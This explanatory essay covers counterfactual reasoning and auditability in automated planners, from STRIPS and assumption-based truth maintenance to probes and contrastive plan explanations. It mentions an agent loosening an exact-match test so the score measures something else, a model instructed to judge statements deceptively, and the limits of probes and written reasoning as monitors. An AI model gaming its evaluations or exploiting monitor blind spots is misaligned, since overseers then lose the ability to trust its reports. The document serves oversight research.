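# Counterfactual reasoning and inspectability in autonomous planning systems

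## What a plan, a branch and a counterfactual are

Automated planning is the field of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can choose a sequence of actions leading from its present situation to a goal. To choose, a planner has to consider courses of action, most of which it will never take. Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what those courses would lead to, or would have led to. Inspectability is the degree to which somebody other than the planner can find, read and check that reasoning. It matters because an observer ordinarily sees only the action taken. For example, an observer can see a warehouse robot turn left or a software agent delete a file, but not the routes or commands they passed over.

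The difficulty grows as people hand over longer tasks. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes users who no longer make each decision themselves but supervise an agent, and who never see some of the decisions that matter most. An agent evaluating a program might replace a test for exact matches with a looser test for similar meaning, which changes what the score measures. The interaction records in the paper's benchmark contain the agent's written paragraphs and its tool calls (commands to an outside program) with their results. Such a record includes a rejected option only if the agent mentioned it.

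### States, actions and plans

The usual notation for planning problems goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver that Nilsson and Fikes (1970) designed for a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) sets out the modern version, in which a planning task is a tuple (F, A, I, G). F is a set of fluents, simple statements that can be true at one time and false at another. A state s is the set of fluents that are true at a given time. I is the initial state, and the goal G is a set of fluents that must all be true at the end.

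A is the set of actions. Each action a has preconditions, which are fluents that must be true, or must be false, before the agent can take it. It also has effects, in two lists: ADD(a) holds the fluents that the action makes true and DEL(a) those that it makes false. If the preconditions hold in s, the transition rule γ gives the next state:

γ(s, a) = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a)

Applying an action removes its deletions from the old state and then adds its additions. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state where it is applied, that ends in a state containing all of the goal G. Actions may also have costs, and a plan with the lowest total cost is optimal.

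An unstated part of the rule is that anything an action's description does not mention stays as it was. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this convention to avoid the frame problem. An earlier system had expressed the results of actions as logical axioms, so it needed further axioms for everything an action left unchanged, such as a box staying put while the robot moves. The STRIPS convention makes those further axioms unnecessary, but its predictions depend on the lists being accurate. If a designer forgets one of an action's effects, the error carries into the predictions for every plan that uses that action.

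For example, an online shop might have an agent that handles a complaint about a missing parcel. The agent can look up the shop's policy, resend the goods by courier, resend them by post, or refund the customer. The initial state is I = {missing, paid}, meaning that the parcel is lost and the shop has the customer's money. The goal is G = {settled}.

| Action | Must be true | Must be false | ADD | DEL |
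|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up policy | missing | policy-known | policy-known | nothing |
| resend by courier | missing, paid | settled | courier-sent, settled | nothing |
| resend by post | missing, paid | settled | post-sent, settled | nothing |
| refund | missing, paid | (none) | refunded, settled | paid |

A branch is one possible course of action from a decision point, together with the states it should lead to. The starting point here has four branches. Three end after one action, because a resend or a refund settles the complaint. The fourth, looking up the policy, leads to a new decision point where the same three endings are available. A planner that stops as soon as it satisfies the goal therefore has six plans to choose from.

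Suppose the agent looks up the policy, which brings it to s = {missing, paid, policy-known}, and then refunds:

γ(s, refund) = (s \ {paid}) ∪ {refunded, settled} = {missing, policy-known, refunded, settled}

The two resends were available at s and the agent took neither, so they are its unchosen alternatives. Neither is available after the refund, because both require *paid*, which the refund deletes and no action in the table adds back. This is how the formalism represents the fact that the shop cannot undo a refund. A resend deletes nothing, so the shop could still refund the customer if the second parcel also got lost.

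Irreversible steps are a natural place for a check. In the simulated back office of *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI supervisor receives a prompt before each irreversible action by the agent. The supervisor can allow the action or, once per run, substitute another. The prompt contains the task, the available tools, the steps so far and the pending action. It does not list the alternatives the agent considered, so the supervisor has to work out the tree of branches itself.

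Nilsson and Fikes also distinguish applying an operator, which turns one description of the world into another, from executing its associated routine, which moves the robot. Applying *refund* to s costs the shop nothing. A planner can apply it a thousand times while deciding to send a courier, and an observer who sees only executions will see the courier being sent but none of the refunds the planner considered.

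### Three questions under one name

Philosophers use "counterfactual" for conditionals about hypothetical possibilities, of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) warns against taking the word too literally, since the condition may turn out to be true. For example, someone can argue that Jones swallowed arsenic by saying that if he had, he would have just the symptoms he has now. The term therefore also covers options that an agent has not yet taken but still might. In writing about planners, the word covers at least three questions, which can have different answers.

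**What would follow if the agent did this?** This question arises at a planner's decision point, and γ is one way to answer it. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) classes it as a question about intervention and writes the answer as P(y | do(x)), the probability of outcome y if one sets X to x. This is not the same as the probability of y in past cases where X happened to be x. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) treats an intervention as fixing a variable's value in place of the mechanism that normally sets it, while all the other mechanisms stay the same. Its example is a clinic where doctors give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients, who would not recover on either treatment, and a second treatment to everyone else. With the example's free parameter at 0.1, the clinic's records show that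 nobody recovers on the first treatment and 37.5 per cent do on the second. But if every patient received the first, 40 per cent would recover, against 30 per cent if every patient received the second. The records rank the treatments wrongly because the first went only to patients who would not recover on either. A shop's agent could make the same mistake by learning from old tickets if the staff had given refunds only to the angriest customers.

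**What would have happened, given what did happen?** Suppose the agent resends a missing parcel by post and the replacement vanishes too. Would a courier have delivered it? Assume that one in ten complaints about missing parcels comes from a wrong address, where neither service can deliver. At a right address the courier always succeeds and the post succeeds nine times in ten. Before the choice, the courier's chance of success is therefore 90 per cent. But the failure of the post is evidence that the address is wrong. Out of 100 complaints, the post would fail in 19, ten because of the address and nine through ordinary loss. A courier would have succeeded only in those nine, so the chance in retrospect is 9/19, or about 47 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is the right one for judging the agent's decision, and the 47 per cent figure for judging how much the decision harmed the customer.

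Pearl writes the retrospective quantity as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. His procedure for computing it starts by updating on what happened and requires a model of the mechanisms at work. Experiments on many cases do not suffice, because nobody can treat a patient and then observe the same patient untreated. In the STRIPS version of the example, the forecast and the retrospective answer are the same, because γ leaves no hidden facts for an outcome to be evidence about. They differ when the planner does not know something relevant, such as the address.

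**What would the planner do if its goals, actions or starting state were different?** If the shop's goal had been {settled, courier-sent}, every plan would have had to include sending the courier, and giving a refund first would have made that impossible. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) look for the smallest change to a problem that makes a wanted kind of plan possible. In one of their examples, a truck and its cargo are at a depot, but the only driver is at a coffee shop and cannot walk to the depot, so no plan exists. Changing the initial state to put the driver at the depot makes a six-action plan possible. They note that other researchers have used "counterfactual" for the smallest change to an existing *plan* that would achieve a different goal, while the survey by Pozanco and colleagues reserves the term for changes to F, A,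 I or G.

An auditor who asks why the agent did not send a courier could mean any of these questions. The auditor can use the forecast to test the agent's judgment, the retrospective answer to measure harm, and the altered problem to find out what the decision depended on.

### Alternatives inside a neural network

STRIPS stores its branches in a data structure that a programmer can print. Many newer planners are neural networks, and researchers need to do some work to show that these contain branches at all.

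A *world model* is what a planner uses to predict the results of actions. It can be written by hand, like the table above, or learned by a network. (Nilsson and Fikes use "world model" to mean a single state.) A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model, a network trained to continue text, picks the next action and issues it as a tool call. The network's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

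A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen piece of information from activations, such as whether the agent is about to issue a refund. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activations at one layer, g turns the raw score into a prediction, and the probe learns W and b from labelled examples. An *intervention on activations* changes them partway through the computation, and the network continues from the changed values. Researchers can add a vector that pushes behaviour in some direction (steering), remove information that a probe has found, or swap in activations from a different input (activation patching).

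*Written reasoning*, or chain of thought, is the text a language model produces before it answers or acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on sufficiently hard tasks the model has to use this text as working memory, because the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can carry out only a limited number of successive steps without it. They also describe the text as an incomplete representation of the reasoning, some of which may happen only in the model's activations.

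### Separate, inspectable, influential

Branches are *separate* when a fact or change in one does not affect another. The simplest way to keep them separate is to copy the whole state for each branch. Nilsson and Fikes thought this infeasible for a robot whose description of its surroundings might run to hundreds of formulas, so STRIPS kept all the formulas in one shared memory and gave each branch a short list of deletions and another of additions. Before examining a branch, the program hid its deletions and made its additions visible, and afterwards it restored the markings. If that last step failed in the shop example, the program would hide *paid* while examining the refund and leave it hidden. When it then examined the courier branch, the resend would appear impossible, even though no refund had been made.

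A branch is *inspectable* when someone other than the planner can find it, read it and check it. It is *influential* when its representation made a difference to the choice, so that with a different estimate of the courier's chances, say, the agent might have acted differently. Each of these properties can occur without the other two:

- The agent works out the courier branch in a clean private copy of the state and then erases it, while a fixed rule to refund all cheap orders has already decided the matter. The branch was separate, but nobody can read it and it changed nothing.
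- Having decided on the refund, the agent writes a note for the file comparing it with a courier, and the note muddles the two by describing a customer who gets both the goods and the money. Anyone can inspect that branch. It was not separate and had no influence.
- Somewhere in the agent's activations the courier's price leaks into the estimate for the post, which makes both resends look expensive and tips the choice towards the refund. No probe finds the estimate. It was influential all the same.

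In practice, information that can be inspected does not always influence what a system does. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftover information from earlier processing that the network never uses again, and a probe will still find it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how far the two differ in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They split its activations into some 16,000 features and ranked these twice, by how closely each aligned with a probe for truth and by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to it. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent,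 and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the contrast shrank to roughly 12 against 8.5 per cent, so the probe-only features seem to have a weak effect rather than none. The task was also a single true-or-false judgment, which is very different from choosing among plans.

Activations can also affect a model's output when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image-processing transformers that count objects. In their middle layers, patching an object's activations changed the network's count, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well but patching had no effect, so an overseer who relied on probes alone would have picked the wrong layer.

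Researchers have tried five ways to make unchosen alternatives available. Some have the planner store every alternative explicitly, in symbols. Some let it plan inside a world model that they have altered. Some search for plans in a network's activations, and others search in the reasoning that a language model writes down. Others run each alternative in its own copy of the environment and observe the result.

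## The case for storing every alternative explicitly

The most direct way to make unchosen alternatives inspectable is to have the planner store each one as data. An overseer can then list the branches, compare any two, and check each step against the rules of the domain. Researchers in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as sentences a person can read, developed several ways to do this between the 1960s and the early 1990s. They mainly wanted to save computing time, but storing the alternatives also makes them unusually easy to audit, provided somebody can write an accurate description of the domain.

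### Names for futures that may never happen

The situation calculus is a logical language for describing change, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out in 1969. In the version common today, do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from taking action a in situation s. If S₀ is the starting point of the shop's complaint about a missing parcel, then

do(refund, do(look up policy, S₀))

names the future in which the agent looks up the policy and then refunds the customer. The name exists whether or not the agent ever does either.

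McCarthy and Hayes thought of a situation as a snapshot of the world. Ray Reiter, who developed the later version, insisted in the Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change (1997) that a situation is a finite sequence of actions: "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history." Two histories can end in the same state, as *Planning with Individuals and Relations*, a textbook chapter on artint.info, points out. In the shop, an agent that looks up the policy and then refunds ends in the same state as one that refunds first, {missing, policy-known, refunded, settled}. An auditor therefore needs the situation, not just the state, to know whether the agent checked the policy before paying out.

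Reiter also stressed that the logic can quantify over situations, so a question about all possible futures can be written as an ordinary sentence in it. For example, ∃s (settled(s) ∧ ¬refunded(s)) means that the shop could have settled the complaint without a refund. A theorem prover that finds a proof of this sentence also finds a plan for settling the complaint that way.

But a planner that names a future must still determine what is true in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. One rule states that painting an object gives it the new colour, and another that moving it gives it the new position. Suppose we paint the object blue and then move it to the garden. The rules imply that it is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.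 This is the frame problem, which the STRIPS convention avoids. A planner faces it when deciding which facts carry over from a decision point into a branch.

Ruling out such changes one by one takes almost M × N extra axioms for M actions and N properties. The shop has four actions and seven fluents, which makes 28 pairs. The action changes the fluent in eight of those pairs, so a designer would have to write axioms for the other 20, such as one stating that looking up a policy does not send a parcel. Logicians wanted to state the STRIPS convention as a rule that an action does not change a property unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a premise to a classical theory never removes a conclusion. The rule implies that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, and that conclusion has to be withdrawn if the object is moved into a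 pot of paint. Researchers developed logics that allow this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

Once a planner can compute what carries over, the simplest design gives every node of the search tree its own full state. The shop's tree has eight nodes, made up of the start, four first actions, and three more after the policy lookup, and a program can print them all. But the copies share nothing, so if the planner learns that the warehouse has no replacement to send, it must correct four separate resend nodes. Any node it misses will still include a parcel that does not exist.

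### One set of beliefs at a time

A truth maintenance system runs alongside a reasoning program and records which conclusions depend on which others. Each record is called a *justification*. *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, a set of teaching notes from Temple University, gives the example of a program that advises a stockbroker to invest millions of dollars. The broker will want reasons, and the program can give them by tracing back through the justifications.

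The records also save computation. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) illustrates this with a puzzle about three variables x, y and z, each either 0 or 1. Constraints require x to differ from y and y to differ from z, but each check involves calculating the factorial of a number around 100,000. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 of these calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which abandons a partial combination once it fails, takes 14, eight of which are avoidable. For example, the program repeats calculations whose results it has thrown away, and changes the value of a variable that had nothing to do with the failure. A program that keeps its justifications can reuse the results and go straight to a choice that caused the failure.

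Early truth maintenance systems marked each statement as believed or not believed, and the believed statements had to be consistent with one another. Such a system can therefore hold only one of the puzzle's two solutions, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), at a time. This limitation, which De Kleer calls the single-state problem, matters a great deal for comparing branches.

In the shop, suppose the program currently assumes that the agent will use the courier, and so concludes that sending the parcel will cost £12. To find the price by post, it has to withdraw that assumption and everything that followed from it, assume that the agent will use the post, and work out which of its older conclusions it can restore. By then it has withdrawn the courier's price, so it never holds both prices at once. Going back was also awkward, because the only direct way to change an assumption in these systems was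 to introduce a contradiction, which the program could not afterwards remove. A programmer could save a snapshot of every belief and restore it later, but conclusions reached under one snapshot would not readily transfer to another.

De Kleer calls the underlying difficulty "yet another instance of the frame problem", because the program must determine which beliefs from one context still hold in the next.

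### Labels

His solution, the assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS), drops the requirement that the whole database be consistent. It labels each statement with a list of the assumptions under which that statement holds.

An *assumption* is a decision to suppose something, such as that the agent uses the courier. A *node* is the system's record for one statement. A justification, written x₁, x₂, … ⇒ n, records that node n follows from the x's taken together. An *assumption set* is any collection of assumptions (de Kleer's own word for it is "environment"). If a contradiction follows from an assumption set, the set is a *nogood*, and so is every larger set that contains it. The *label* of a node is a list of assumption sets, and the ATMS keeps every label to four requirements:

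- Consistent: no set in the label is a nogood.
- Sound: the node follows from each set in the label, given the justifications.
- Complete: every consistent set from which the node follows contains some set in the label.
- Minimal: no set in the label contains another.

Together these imply that a node holds in a consistent assumption set E exactly when some set in its label is a subset of E. The program can therefore check whether a statement is true in a branch with a subset test, without rebuilding anything. De Kleer's implementation assigned each assumption one bit in a string, which reduces the test to a couple of machine operations.

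For an overseer, soundness means that branches stay separate, so a fact from one does not turn up in another where it does not belong. Completeness means that the label includes every way of reaching the conclusion. Minimality means that each listed set contains only assumptions the conclusion needs.

For the missing parcel, take three assumptions. Two are choices, *courier* and *post*, and the third is the supposition that a replacement is *in-stock*. A designer enters four justifications:

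courier, in-stock ⇒ parcel sent

post, in-stock ⇒ parcel sent

courier ⇒ costs £12

parcel sent, costs £12 ⇒ parcel sent for £12

The label of an assumption is just the set containing that assumption. To compute the label of *parcel sent*, the system goes through its justifications, picks one set from the label of each antecedent, and forms the union. The first justification gives {courier} ∪ {in-stock} and the second gives {post} ∪ {in-stock}, so:

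label(parcel sent) = {{courier, in-stock}, {post, in-stock}}

The set of all three assumptions would also get a parcel sent, but it contains both of these, so minimality keeps it out.

The shop does not want to send two replacements, and the designer adds the justification *courier, post ⇒ contradiction*. That makes {courier, post} a nogood. The label of *parcel sent* does not change, but the new rule matters for *parcel sent for £12*. That node's antecedents have the labels {{courier, in-stock}, {post, in-stock}} and {{courier}}, which produce two unions. One is {courier, in-stock}. The other is {courier, post, in-stock}, and it represents the sort of mistake that separation is meant to prevent, a posted parcel at the courier's price. The system deletes it because it contains the nogood. (In this case minimality would have removed it too.)

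Now the couriers go on strike. The designer enters the strike as a premise, a fact that depends on no assumptions, and adds the justification *strike, courier ⇒ contradiction*. The set {courier} becomes a nogood by itself, and every set that contains courier is ruled out too.

| Assumption set | Does "parcel sent" follow? | After the rule against using both | After the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } | no | remains | remains |
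| {courier} | no | remains | disappears |
| {post} | no | remains | remains |
| {in-stock} | no | remains | remains |
| {courier, post} | no | disappears | – |
| {courier, in-stock} | yes | remains | disappears |
| {post, in-stock} | yes | remains | remains |
| {courier, post, in-stock} | yes | disappears | – |

The number of sets falls from eight to six and then to four. The label of *parcel sent* shrinks to {{post, in-stock}}, and the labels of the two nodes that mention £12 become empty. The system does not have to retract or rebuild anything in the post branch.

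The shrunken label can mislead an auditor. If the agent chose before the strike, the courier was a real alternative at the time, but the label no longer lists it. The justification *courier, in-stock ⇒ parcel sent* is still in the database, so the auditor can recover the branch, but only if they know to look for it. Entering the strike as a fourth assumption would be better. There are then 16 possible sets of assumptions. The rule against using both services leaves 12, and the strike removes only {courier, strike} and {courier, in-stock, strike}. The label of *parcel sent* keeps {courier, in-stock}, so the auditor can compare the courier branch with and without the strike.

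De Kleer recommends much the same technique for any justification that someone may later want to withdraw. The designer attaches an extra assumption to the justification, and the program withdraws the justification by contradicting that assumption. Deleting a justification outright is a bad idea because, if it had contributed to a nogood, the system may have to reinstate other nogoods and revise labels throughout the database.

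Labels also do not depend on the order in which assumptions and justifications arrive. Two auditors who rebuild the database from the same justifications will get the same labels, even if one enters the strike first.

### Actions that delete facts

Labels suit suppositions better than actions. Adding an assumption to a set never removes a conclusion unless it makes the whole set contradictory. Actions, however, often remove facts. A refund, for example, deletes *paid*. If the branch after the refund were just the starting assumptions plus one for the refund, *paid* would still follow.

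Earlier AI languages such as Conniver and QA4 handled deletion easily by using a tree of contexts. Each child context started with its parent's facts and recorded only its own additions and deletions. But these languages were worse at recording which facts depended on which. Nado and Morris combine the two approaches in *Method for representing a directed acyclic graph of worlds*, a patent assigned to the software company IntelliCorp. IntelliCorp offered worlds of this kind in KEE, its toolkit for building expert systems.

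In this scheme, each *world* stands for an action or a state. It has its own assumption and inherits those of all its ancestors. When a world adds a fact, the system justifies the fact by that world and a *nondeletion assumption*, which supposes that the fact has not been deleted since. When a later world deletes the fact, the system records a nogood containing that world's assumption and the nondeletion assumption.

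Let W₀ be the starting world of the complaint, where *paid* is true with nondeletion assumption N, so the label of *paid* is {{W₀, N}}. Let W₁ be the world after a refund and W₂ the world after a resend by courier. The refund adds the nogood {W₁, N}. The program finds that *paid* holds in a world if some set in the label meets two conditions: the world has inherited every world assumption in the set, and none of the world's own or inherited assumptions forms a deletion nogood with the set's nondeletion assumption. W₂ meets both conditions because it inherits W₀ and has no assumption that forms a nogood with N. W₁ fails the second because of {W₁, N}. Since that nogood contains W₁, the deletion cannot affect W₂, whereas in the shared memory of STRIPS it could.

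The scheme also had to change how an ATMS attributes contradictions. A contradiction might depend on a nondeletion assumption as well as on some worlds, but only the worlds represent choices. Nado and Morris therefore have the system remove nondeletion assumptions from ordinary nogoods, so that it attributes the contradiction to the worlds alone.

A world may have more than one parent, so a planner can develop two parts of a plan independently and then merge them. Merging is hard because a merged world combines the changes without fixing their order. For example, merging W₁ with W₂ produces a world in which the customer has both the goods and the money. The agent could reach that world by sending the courier first and refunding afterwards, but not in the reverse order, because a resend requires *paid*. The merged set of facts doesn't record this difference.

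The problem gets worse if one line of action deletes a fact and then restores it. Suppose one clerk refunds the customer and charges the card again, while another clerk, working from the same starting point, only refunds. Whether the customer has paid in the merged world depends on which clerk acted last. By the two-part test alone, the customer has paid, because the second charge comes with a new nondeletion assumption that the other clerk's refund did not affect. A planner that relied on that result would be assuming an order of events that nobody specified. The patent treats merge ambiguity as a separate case, and an overseer has good reason to trust facts in merged worlds less than facts in a single line of action.

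### What it costs

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible assumption sets, but De Kleer argued that an ATMS was practical even with 1,000 assumptions, where the number of sets has over 300 digits. The system avoids listing them all by recording only the smallest sets that support a conclusion and the smallest nogoods. In practice, these nogoods tend to be small, and each tends to rule out many sets at once. De Kleer also argued that it is hard to construct a problem that forces the system to consider every set, unless the problem takes about 2ⁿ steps to set up or has 2ⁿ solutions.

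Ordinary problems can have very many solutions, though. Suppose the shop has ten missing parcels and can send each replacement by courier or post. The label of *All ten sent* then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal assumption sets, one for each combination, all consistent. With 30 parcels there are over a billion. De Kleer stated that his system is oriented to finding all solutions and that getting it to find fewer takes extra work.

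Some of the computation goes into reasoning about branches that nobody needs. *Focusing the ATMS* (Forbus and de Kleer, 1988) gives the example of a program that helps design computer chips. It starts on a CMOS design, and then outside circumstances force a switch to gallium arsenide. The CMOS design is now irrelevant, but a standard ATMS-based program will keep elaborating it because it contains no contradiction.

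Their remedy is to give the system a *focus*, the assumption set that underlies the current task. A rule runs only when its antecedents follow from the focus, whereas earlier systems ran any rule whose antecedents could be true together. If a task's focus turns out to be contradictory, the system notifies the reasoner, which decides what to do next.

Forbus and de Kleer tested the focused method on the puzzle SEND + MORE = MONEY, in which each letter stands for a digit. The standard method ran 4,163 rules, a method with automatic backtracking ran 1,923, and the focused method ran 1,454, about 65 per cent fewer than the standard one. They also gave their programs six textbook logic problems. The choice of rule strategy made little difference until they added irrelevant premises, which led to wasted work under the other strategies but didn't change the number of rules run under the focused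 one. These are small problems, and the rule counts leave out the work of updating labels, which still happened across the whole database.

Focusing makes a planner harder to audit because the planner works out in detail only the branches it has focused on. The database may still contain the assumptions for an unchosen alternative, but very few conclusions about where it would have led. An empty label might mean either that the conclusion is impossible in every branch or that the planner has not derived it yet.

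Labels explode because the system combines every set in one antecedent's label with every set in the next, so the number of sets multiplies. *CATMS* (DeCoste and Collins, 1991) can stop this by turning an intermediate conclusion into an assumption. With the ten parcels, it could treat *parcel 1 sent*, *parcel 2 sent* and so on as assumptions. The label of *all ten sent* then holds one set of ten assumptions instead of 1,024 sets. To test a particular combination of couriers and posts, the program first adds every assumption that the combination implies, including the ten new ones, and then makes the usual subset test. DeCoste and Collins found that it worked well on many problems to convert a node to an assumption whenever the number of combinations would exceed about 50.

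They compared CATMS with de Kleer's program inside a system that reasons about physical devices:

| | Mechanical linkage, ATMS | Mechanical linkage, CATMS | Two containers, ATMS | Two containers, CATMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption sets | 4,270 | 810 | 188 | 135 |
| Average sets per label | 9.91 | 1.46 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Running time (seconds) | 479.9 | 244.4 | 36.4 | 33.5 |

CATMS cut the number of assumption sets by about four fifths on the linkage problem and halved the running time. It saved only three seconds on the smaller problem, which involved two containers with liquid flowing between them. The comparison probably understates the benefit, since CATMS lacked many of the programming tricks that made de Kleer's version fast.

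Compressing the labels defers some of the computation until someone asks a question. DeCoste and Collins acknowledge that some programs, including one for diagnosing faults, need the full labels, and that compression cannot keep computation from growing exponentially when the number of queries is itself exponential. An auditor may also need the full labels. The compressed label shows that the shop can send all ten parcels, but not which combinations of services it could use, and listing those requires expanding the label again.

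### A faithful record of a faulty model

The main objection to this approach is that its labels are sound and complete only relative to the justifications someone has entered. Suppose the courier does not deliver to islands and nobody entered that fact. For a customer on an island, the label of *parcel sent* will still contain {courier, in-stock}. The system has computed the label correctly, so an auditor who checks it against the justifications will find no error. The ATMS cannot detect the gap because it treats each statement as an unanalysed symbol. According to Temple University's notes on such systems, even p and not-p are unrelated unless someone enters a justification linking them.

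A more careful designer could add the islands, but critics doubt that care is enough in an open-ended setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. Moving the cup also moves any spoon in it, and a designer can write a rule for that. But which consequences are relevant depends on the task. Someone making tea wants to know that the cup is now easy to fill, while someone cleaning the cupboard wants to know that the shelf beneath it is now clear. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no limit can be set in advance on what might matter. Hubert Dreyfus, another critic, foresaw a regress in which a program needs a context to tell what is relevant and a wider context to recognise that one. On this view, symbolic AI succeeded in areas like chess because the relevant facts were fixed beforehand.

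Defenders of symbolic AI reply that people also overlook the consequences of their actions, as beginners at chess often do, and that it is unreasonable to expect a program to foresee everything. Fodor objected that a designer cannot work out where to set a program's limits just from the fact that people have limits. But much of the philosophical argument is about whether such systems could match or explain human thought. Someone who only wants a useful program for handling parcels can set that question aside and ask whether the model covers parcels well enough.

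There is also an engineering reply, and I think it is the better one for auditing.

The system makes the mistake about islands because one justification is missing. Once somebody notices, they can add *courier, island address ⇒ contradiction*, and the system will remove only the assumption sets it affects. A learned world model can make the same mistake, but nobody can correct it by adding a justification. The reply is strongest where the domain is narrow and its rules change slowly, as in a shop's complaints desk. It is much weaker for an agent that browses the web or writes software, where new kinds of fact appear daily and nobody has time to write the justifications.

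Even with a perfect model, the stored branches may not have influenced the choice. De Kleer's design separates the problem solver, which makes the decisions, from the ATMS, which keeps track of what follows from what. The problem solver could ignore correct labels and follow a fixed rule, such as the one about refunding cheap orders. While trying to avoid wasted work, De Kleer found a related problem when the problem solver used the labels to decide what to do next without informing the ATMS. He proposed a protocol that requires the problem solver to communicate all such decisions explicitly. An auditor would want the final choice recorded just as explicitly, with the rule that ranked the branches stored beside them, so that an explanation of why the courier was not chosen can be checked against the record.

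## Asking a planner why it did not do something else

A truth maintenance system can answer questions about an unchosen alternative only if its database already covers that alternative. Most planners keep no such database. They search until they find a good enough plan, often using a rough estimate of the distance to the goal, so the search may never have generated the branch an overseer asks about. But if the planner has an explicit model of its actions, someone can use that model to work out the missing branch afterwards.

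### Facts and foils

Most questions about plans are *contrastive*, meaning they have the form "why A rather than B?", where A is what the planner did and B is the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, which can cause misunderstandings. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and said it was because the money was there. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything. An auditor who asks why the shop's agent gave a refund might likewise mean a refund rather than a resend, or a refund rather than no action.

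Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions. All but 11 were "why" questions, and 151 were contrastive questions about a particular decision in the plan. Participants most often asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out (75 questions). They also asked why the planner took one action at a certain point rather than another (35) and why it had left an action out (17). The participants already knew the planner's model, which probably affected what they asked. When engineers introduced a planner for automated drilling, its users first asked about the model in general and asked about particular actions only once they trusted it.

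In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) propose a direct way to answer a contrastive question. A program follows the original plan up to the point where the questioner would have acted differently, inserts the questioner's action, and plans again from the resulting state. However, the planner may undo the inserted action. If the questioner makes a warehouse robot turn left, the new plan may turn it round and send it along the old route. Forbidding a return to the earlier state does not solve this, because the robot can rejoin the old route a few steps later. The questioner still learns how much time or distance the detour adds.

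### Turning the question into a planning problem

Krarup and colleagues generalise this method and call it *model restriction*. They treat the foil as a constraint φ on plans and combine it with the planner's model Π to make a hypothetical model, Π × φ. Every plan for Π × φ must also be a plan for Π that satisfies φ.

Suppose the shop's agent looked up the policy and then refunded the customer. Looking up the policy is free and the refund costs £20. Replacement goods cost the shop £10, and sending them costs another £12 by courier or £4 by post. An auditor asks, "Why refund the customer rather than send replacements?"

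1. **State the constraint.** The plan must contain a resend and must not contain a refund.
2. **Compile it into the task.** The program adds a fluent *resent*, which both resend actions make true, and includes it in the goal. By itself, this would allow a plan that resends the goods and then refunds the customer too. The program therefore adds a second fluent, *not-refunded*, which is true at the start and which a refund deletes. The goal becomes {settled, resent, not-refunded}.
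3. **Solve the new task.** The same planner can do this, because the constraint is now an ordinary part of the task. The cheapest solution is to resend by post.
4. **Check and compare.** The program confirms that the new plan works in the original model and shows the two plans side by side.

| Plan | Cost | Still possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| look up policy, refund | £20 | no resend |
| resend by courier | £22 | a refund |
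| resend by post | £14 | a refund |

If the auditor had asked specifically about the courier, the answer would have supported the agent, because a courier costs £2 more than a refund. But the post is £6 cheaper, so either the planner stopped searching before it found the cheapest plan, or it ranked plans by something other than these costs.

Answers like this are common. Krarup and colleagues generated random questions about problems from planning competitions and had a planner solve the restricted versions. On the harder problems, many of the resulting plans were better than the originals. In one case, replacing a single action shortened a plan from about 256 time units to 171. Although a constraint can only remove solutions, it can steer the search away from an unpromising region, so a planner with a time limit may find a better plan.

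The answer also depends on how the program interprets the foil. In one of their examples, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. A robot must set up a shelf before either can unload onto it, and a robot holding a pallet cannot set one up. Suppose a user asks why Tom sets up a shelf at a certain moment rather than picking up the pallet beside him. If Tom picks it up *at that moment*, both robots are holding pallets with no shelf ready, and they can never finish. If Tom only has to pick it up *at some point*, there is a plan that takes 23.5 time units, compared with 20 for the original. An auditor who heard only the first answer might wrongly conclude that Tom could never have carried the pallet.

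A planner can also satisfy a constraint in a pointless way. When the researchers required Tom to set up a shelf that the task did not need, the new plan had him set it up and then carry on as before. When they then required the shelf to contribute to the goal, Tom put a pallet on it, picked the pallet up again and delivered it, and the plan grew to 29 units. The user did not learn from either plan whether the shelf had a sensible use.

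Answering these questions was usually quick, with a median extra planning time under four seconds for each of the 12 test problems. But the planner found no plan within its time limit, generally three minutes, for 86 of the 840 restricted problems. Removing an action from the plan was the hardest kind of request, with 30 failures in 120. These failures do not prove that the alternatives were impossible.

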